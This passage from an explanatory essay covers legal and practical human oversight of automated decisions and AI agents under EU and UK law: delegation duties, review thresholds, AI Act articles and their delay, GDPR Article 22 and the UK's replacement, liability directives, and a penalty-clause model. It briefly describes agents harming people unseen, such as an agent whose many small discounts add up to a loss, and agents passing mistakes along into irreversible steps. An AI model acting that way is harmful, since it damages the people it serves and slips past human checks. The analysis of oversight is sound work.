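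A manager who approved each sale might have let many of these through, because a single cheap cube or discount is not unusual and the loss came from many such sales together.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles dozens of emails an hour for a research leader. If she spent 30 seconds checking each of 40 emails, it would take 20 minutes of every hour and remove much of the benefit of the agent. If she checked only weekly totals, she would not learn about a leak of confidential information until after the harm was done.

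They propose that she do most of her oversight before and after the agent works. She sets rules in advance, including when the agent must stop and ask her. Afterwards she inspects the records and improves the rules. In their view, she is answerable for the results even if she did nothing wrong, because she had the chance to take precautions. This is a moral duty to account for what happened, and it does not by itself entitle anyone to damages.

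### Putting the duty on the decision to delegate

*Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, by the lawyer Artzt and the AI researcher deVadoss, proposes a legal counterpart. The law would focus on who gave the system its authority rather than on whether a human was nominally involved. A company that lets an agent act without prior review would take on legal duties by making that choice. It would have to define beforehand what the agent may do. If several companies were involved, they would have to agree explicitly on who is responsible for what. The agent would need human approval only above clear thresholds, with a stricter standard for decisions on matters such as jobs, housing and health care. The person approving would need enough information, authority and time to stop the action.

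People can examine the decision to delegate, even when they can't review each action that follows. Nobody could have reviewed each movement of Uber's car. A regulator could have asked why Uber wanted to remove the second employee and what would replace her, but Arizona had no process for doing so.

An operator that pays for only some of its mistakes has reason to set the threshold for human review too high. Suppose an airline's AI agent decides refund claims and gets 2% of them wrong, and that a reviewer costs €4 per case and catches half the mistakes (all figures are invented). Reviewing 100 cases costs €400 and catches one mistake on average, so review is worthwhile where a mistake does more than €400 of harm. But if the airline expects to pay for only one mistake in five, it will set the threshold at €2,000. Claims where a mistake would do between €400 and €2,000 of harm would then go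 unreviewed, even though reviewing them would be worth the cost. To get them reviewed, the law would have to set the threshold itself or make the airline pay for more of its mistakes.

A threshold for single actions also misses harm that builds up gradually, as in Claude's shop. An agent with a €400 limit could make 50 payments of €100 without asking anyone. Limits should therefore also cover totals, and any action that is hard to reverse should need approval, however small. Artzt and deVadoss point out that when several agents work together, one can accept another's mistake as fact, which can lead to an irreversible step before a person sees any of it.

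Rules and records are also useless if nobody enforces the rules or reviews the records. Uber banned phones in its cars and had hours of video from inside them, but it seldom watched the video or checked whether anyone obeyed the ban. An operator's liability should depend on what it did with such records, since keeping them is easy.

### When the operator does not know the system

The main objection to making operators responsible is that they may not understand what they are using. Uber had built its own driving software, but a company that uses an AI agent often rents it from a vendor that built it on a third company's model. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the gaps in knowledge between these companies, and that the EU AI Act's disclosure duties for vendors do not adequately address them. The operator may not know which failures the vendor has already seen, or that a recent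 update changed how the agent behaves.

This weakens deterrence, but an operator can do a lot without understanding the model. Air Canada could have stopped its chatbot from answering questions about refunds, or honoured the answers it gave. A company can limit how much an agent may spend and which files it may open. If the company cannot learn enough to set sensible limits for an important task, it should not delegate that task.

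Such limits will not remove a fault in the model, which only the vendor can fix for all its customers. The British act deals with this by making one company responsible for how the car drives and another for running the service. A similar division for agents would make the vendor responsible for the model and the operator responsible for the task, permissions and thresholds. This division would be harder to apply, because vague instructions, poor data and a weakness in the model often cause an agent's failures together.

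The injured person should not have to work out who owes what. In *Benavides*, the judgment covered only a third of the victims' losses because of how the jury divided the fault, and blame for an agent assembled by three companies could be split in even more ways. It would be better to let the victim claim everything from the operator, which could then recover the vendor's share, as a British insurer can after a crash. But a restaurant that rents a booking agent on standard terms cannot negotiate them, so the law would also have to stop vendors from using their contracts to exclude the operator's claim.

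## How EU and UK law now combine the two designs

The EU gives people a right to human review in the GDPR and puts separate oversight duties on vendors and operators in its AI Act of 2024. The UK has kept the right to review but dropped most of the prohibition that came with it. As of December 2026, the EU's new oversight duties are still a year from taking effect.

### Three articles of the AI Act

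The AI Act's oversight duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, which include software that assesses creditworthiness, screens job applicants or helps decide on public benefits. Anna's bank uses such a system, so three of the Act's articles are relevant to her case.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it means for Anna |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Vendor | The software must be designed so that a bank employee can understand, override and stop it |
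| 26 | Operator | The bank must give this job to someone with the competence, training, authority and support to do it |
| 86 | Operator | The bank must explain the software's role and the main elements of the decision if she asks |

Article 14 also requires that the reviewer be able to stay alert to automation bias. For facial recognition and other remote biometric identification, two people must usually confirm a match separately before the operator acts on it.

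An operator that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, even if nobody complains. Each member state sets its own penalties for breaches of Article 86, and that maximum does not apply to them.

Article 86 fills a gap in the GDPR. Under the Amsterdam court's reading, the driver Uber had interviewed had no right to an explanation of the software, because a human took part in the decision. Article 86 applies whenever a high-risk system's output was the basis for a decision that seriously affects someone, even if an employee made it. But it does not entitle Anna to a new decision, for which she still needs Article 22 of the GDPR or the new credit rules.

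### Being able to oversee and doing it

The AI Act does not specify how many decisions the reviewer must examine or what share of the errors she should catch. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, points out that Article 14 requires only that a human be able to override the system, not that one be present. A regulator can check that the operator appointed and trained someone, but this reveals little about whether that person would notice a mistake.

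Bauer cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with an AI's help. The clinicians were qualified and free to disagree with the software, so an operator could satisfy much of Article 26 and still have poor oversight.

Suppose Anna's bank trains its reviewer and gives her full authority to override decisions, but assigns her so many files that she rarely uses it. The vendor has met its duty, because the override works. The bank may have breached its duty to support the reviewer, but the act does not say how much support is enough. A regulator would have a much easier case if the act required the bank to measure its reviewers' correction rate, for example by planting files with known mistakes.

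The Commission has at least tried to stop operators from avoiding the high-risk rules by adding a powerless reviewer. Under its draft guidelines, on which it consulted until 23 June 2026, a high-risk system remains high-risk if the added reviewer cannot overturn its output.

AI agents widen the gap. Gardhouse and colleagues find the act's oversight provisions ill-suited to systems that are meant to work largely without humans. Many agents also fall outside the high-risk class, so neither Article 14 nor Article 26 applies to them. For example, an agent that handles a company's emails could do a lot of damage without being used in credit, hiring or any other area the act lists as high-risk.

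### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to systems such as the one Anna's bank uses. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them.

| Type of high-risk system | New date |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as credit, hiring, education and justice | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery | 2 August 2028 |

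Article 86 is in a different chapter of the act, but it depends on the same high-risk classification. People will therefore probably get little use out of it before December 2027 either.

Even then, the duties will not cover every system. The act generally applies to a system put on the market before the deadline only once somebody significantly changes its design, although public authorities must comply by 2030 regardless. A bank that buys its scoring software in November 2027 could run it for years without an Article 26 reviewer.

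### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a second package, the Digital Omnibus, which would have amended Article 22 of the GDPR. The article would have stated that operators may make solely automated decisions only under the three existing conditions, such as necessity for a contract, instead of stating a right "not to be subject to" such decisions.

This change of wording matters less than it seems, because a rule that permits something only under three conditions still prohibits it in all other cases. The Court of Justice read Article 22 as this kind of prohibition in the SCHUFA judgment. The safeguards in Article 22(3), including human intervention, would have stayed, though critics worried that people would find it harder to rely on the article if it no longer mentioned a right.

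The more serious objection concerned the word "necessary". Under the Article 29 Working Party's guidelines, a bank cannot call automation necessary for a contract if it could achieve the same goal effectively by less intrusive means, such as having employees decide. The Commission's text would have let the bank rely on the contract even if a human could have made the decision. The bank would only have had to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated methods.

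Nearly every operator in an Article 22 dispute has a contract with the person affected or is considering one. Uber, for example, could have argued that automatic suspensions were necessary for its contracts with drivers, even though it had staff who could have checked each case. It would still have owed the drivers a review afterwards, but the prohibition behind its €825 million fine would have been much weaker.

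The member states removed the rewrite in their compromise text and agreed their negotiating position on the package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The next step, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, is a trilogue, in which the Council negotiates the final text with the European Parliament and the Commission. The old Article 22 therefore still applies in December 2026. The negotiators could restore the Commission's wording, but would first have to overcome the member states' resistance.

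### What the liability directives leave out

The Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 would also have made it easier to sue AI vendors and operators in cases where the claimant had to prove fault. It would have let courts order defendants to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that the defendant's fault led to the harmful output. The Commission dropped the proposal from its work programme in February 2025, and Bauer notes that it has no successor.

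The new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer strictly liable for defects. A court can presume a likely defect, or its likely effects, if the technology makes them excessively hard to prove. This helps injured people, who would otherwise need an expert like the one who recovered Tesla's crash data.

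However, the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data. It excludes property and data used solely for work. Purely financial loss, discrimination and invasion of privacy do not give someone a claim on their own. Someone injured by a defective self-driving car could claim under the directive, but Anna, who paid more interest because of a stranger's debt, and a job applicant rejected by biased software could not.

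The directive also mostly leaves out operators. A bank that uses another company's software counts as a manufacturer only if it substantially modifies the product. The new rules apply only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so older software stays under the old rules.

The withdrawn directive would have been more useful for decisions like these, because it covered operators and any harm that national law compensates. Without it, Anna has to rely on Article 82 of the GDPR, which requires her to show that the bank breached the regulation, or on national law with its ordinary rules of proof. EU law now makes vendors strictly liable for physical harm, but most people harmed by an automated decision still have to prove that somebody broke a rule.

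### The UK's Articles 22A to 22D

The UK copied the GDPR into its own law when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then replaced Article 22 with four new articles, in force since 5 February 2026:

- **Article 22A** defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. In judging this, one has to consider how far the decision rests on profiling.
- **Article 22B** keeps a prohibition for sensitive data, such as health data, with narrow exceptions.
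- **Article 22C** requires safeguards for all solely automated decisions with significant effects. The operator must tell people about the decision, and let them give their view, obtain human intervention and contest the result.
- **Article 22D** lets the government specify by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement or a significant effect.

A British bank can now usually rely on its legitimate interests to automate its refusals, as it already could for most other uses of data. It no longer needs a contract, a special law or Anna's consent. But if it uses her health data, the stricter rule applies.

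Roughly this arrangement would have let Uber keep deactivating drivers automatically and wait for objections. A British regulator can still fine an operator that offers no safeguards, but can no longer fine one merely for leaving humans out of an ordinary decision. Protection now depends far more on whether people use the safeguards, though the duty to inform them should help.

Computer Weekly reported that Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, believed the 2025 act had decimated protection against automated decisions. That is a fair description of the change to the prohibition, which was the part of the law that protected people who never complained, but it overstates the loss of protection for sensitive data and for people who ask for a review.

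The power in Article 22D is also risky because ministers could use a single regulation to change which decisions have safeguards, without a new act of Parliament. Computer Weekly's *Regulating automated decision making in the Data Use and Access Bill* warned before the act passed that ministers could use the power to waive restrictions where a human cannot practicably influence the technology. They could instead use it to set a demanding standard.

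### How much the humans are involved

As under the GDPR, human involvement both determines whether the safeguards apply and is itself one of them, so how often operators really involve a human matters a great deal. *Humans in the Lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's councils, described this double role shortly before the change.

The available evidence comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. According to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84% of organisations that use AI say they check its outputs, but only 67% report significant checking, and 2% report no oversight at all. These figures are self-reported and cover all kinds of AI, including uses that involve no decision about a person. They also don't show how many mistakes the checks find.

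Only 1% of British businesses, and 10% of large ones, said in 2024 that they used automated decision-making. The ICO suspects that the figure is low partly because many businesses call their systems "decision support". In finance, where 75% of firms use AI, 55% of the applications involve some automated decision-making, but just 2% of those are fully autonomous. For nearly all the rest, the customer's right to a review depends on whether the human involvement is meaningful, and a bank would probably rather say that it is than offer a customer like Anna an appeal.

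The ICO also commissioned research on public attitudes to automated decisions in recruitment. Participants were very worried about fully automated hiring and considered meaningful human oversight important, but had a limited understanding of how such systems work. They wanted employers to tell them clearly when software was in use and how it reached decisions. The findings make it doubtful that applicants will recognise a case for review without a good explanation. The research did not measure how many rejections were wrong.

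The ICO's guidance on the new rules was still a draft when the ICO published this evidence for consultation in March 2026. The draft covers what makes a decision solely automated and what each of the four safeguards requires. The ICO planned to publish a revised impact assessment with the final version. Operators gained new freedom to automate before the guidance on its limits was final.

### The Joint Committee on vendors and operators

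The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both houses, published a much more critical assessment on 14 September 2026. Its summary of findings, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), calls for stronger rules on automated decisions and states that having a "human in the loop" does not by itself make human involvement meaningful.

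Crick (2026) explains in *Human rights in the loop* that, under the committee's standard, the reviewer should know enough, and be independent enough, to reach a view that is not simply shaped by the software's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer must be allowed, and practically able, to act on that view in the time available. Polish employment advisers whose managers discouraged overrides would not have met this condition, even if they had known which categories were wrong.

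The committee's other main complaint is about how responsibility is divided. UK law mostly applies when an organisation starts using a system, and regulators cannot test a system beforehand or stop its release. In its full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026), the committee argues that vendors have far too much freedom to pass liability to operators, which are often less powerful and worse placed to find the risks. It wants responsibility to fall on whoever is best able to prevent the harm.

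That principle is right, but it does not always make the vendor responsible. Uber wrote its own fraud rules, Cigna wrote its own list of accepted tests, and the Australian government chose to average people's incomes. In those cases the operator was best able to prevent the harm. The committee's argument is stronger for a small employer that rents a hiring tool it cannot inspect, but even then only the employer can decide whether its recruiters have time to question a score.

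Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, reports that the committee's proposals would require every company in the supply chain to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, with duties that depend on its role and the seriousness of the risk. High-risk systems would need approval before use. Operators would have to disclose when they use AI in ways that significantly affect people, and a new regulator could take systems off the market.

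None of this is law. The government missed its 14 November 2026 deadline to respond, according to the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), a letter from campaigners to the prime minister published on 1 December. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the government has made no commitments.

### A model of penalties for failed oversight

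A contract might reveal whether oversight is real if regulators cannot easily tell. Bauer models a firm that sells expert work done largely by AI, such as an audit or the reading of a scan. The firm claims that its staff can catch the AI's mistakes, but the client cannot tell from the finished work whether this is true. The firm can, however, promise to pay a penalty if the work proves wrong. This promise costs less for a firm with good reviewers, so a large enough penalty distinguishes it from a firm whose review is nominal.

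The penalty has to exceed the client's loss, because the client will not be able to prove every failure:

**required multiple of the loss = 1 ÷ (chance of proof × (1 − shared error))**

Shared error measures how far the work and the check on it contain the same mistakes because both rely on the same AI model. If the chance of proof is 80% and shared error is 40%, the penalty has to be about 2.1 times the loss. The same reasoning applied in the loan example, where a one-in-five chance of liability called for an award of five times the harm.

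Courts do not enforce every penalty, however. Since 2015, English courts have refused to enforce one that is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the party it protects. Bauer makes three assumptions about how they would treat these clauses:

- A court enforces the penalty in full if it accepts that keeping capable human reviewers is a legitimate interest. Otherwise it awards only the actual loss.
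- It accepts this only if such a clause would really distinguish good firms from bad ones, given how much the market expects courts to enforce.
- The required multiple varies from case to case.

Expectations about enforcement can therefore be self-fulfilling. If market participants expect courts to enforce large penalties, the clauses work, which gives courts a reason to enforce them. The clauses do not work when participants expect little enforcement, and courts then see nothing to protect. Bauer's figures for England assume that courts would enforce penalties of at most four times the loss. The table applies his formula from two starting points, with expectations adjusting fully in each round.

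| Round | Expected multiple, starting at 2.0 | Expected multiple, starting at 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.38 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.98 | 1.00 |

Above the tipping point of 1.77, expectations rise to four times the loss. Below it, they fall to the loss itself, and then no penalty can prove that the reviewers are good.

Bauer's main result is that a temporary shock can do permanent damage. In January 2026 insurers began to exclude generative AI from some cover, which limits what firms can credibly promise to pay. In his example, firms can pay only 1.5 times the loss. Expectations recover if this lasts one period, but after three they fall below the tipping point and do not recover, even when the insurance returns.

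A computer has checked the core proofs in this argument, so any doubts are about the assumptions. Bauer knows of no court that has accepted human oversight as a legitimate interest, and a single ruling against it would make the model unworkable in that country. The English figure of four comes from a dispute over the default interest on a loan. Firms could also write the payment as a price adjustment, which courts do not review as a penalty, so the trap can at most force them to redraft the contract.

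The model has little direct bearing on EU and UK law. Statutes set the fines under the AI Act and the GDPR, so the rules on penalty clauses do not limit them. Anna cannot negotiate such a clause with her bank. The bank could demand one from its software vendor, which would be useful while the AI Act's duties are on hold. But the Joint Committee found that many operators lack the bargaining power to do so.

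The importance of proof does carry over. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, and vendors and operators to keep the logs for at least six months. A log that shows a reviewer approving 50 refusals in ten seconds would be strong evidence that the review was nominal. But that minimum is short. One of the patients who sued Cigna learned about its software five years after the company denied his claim.
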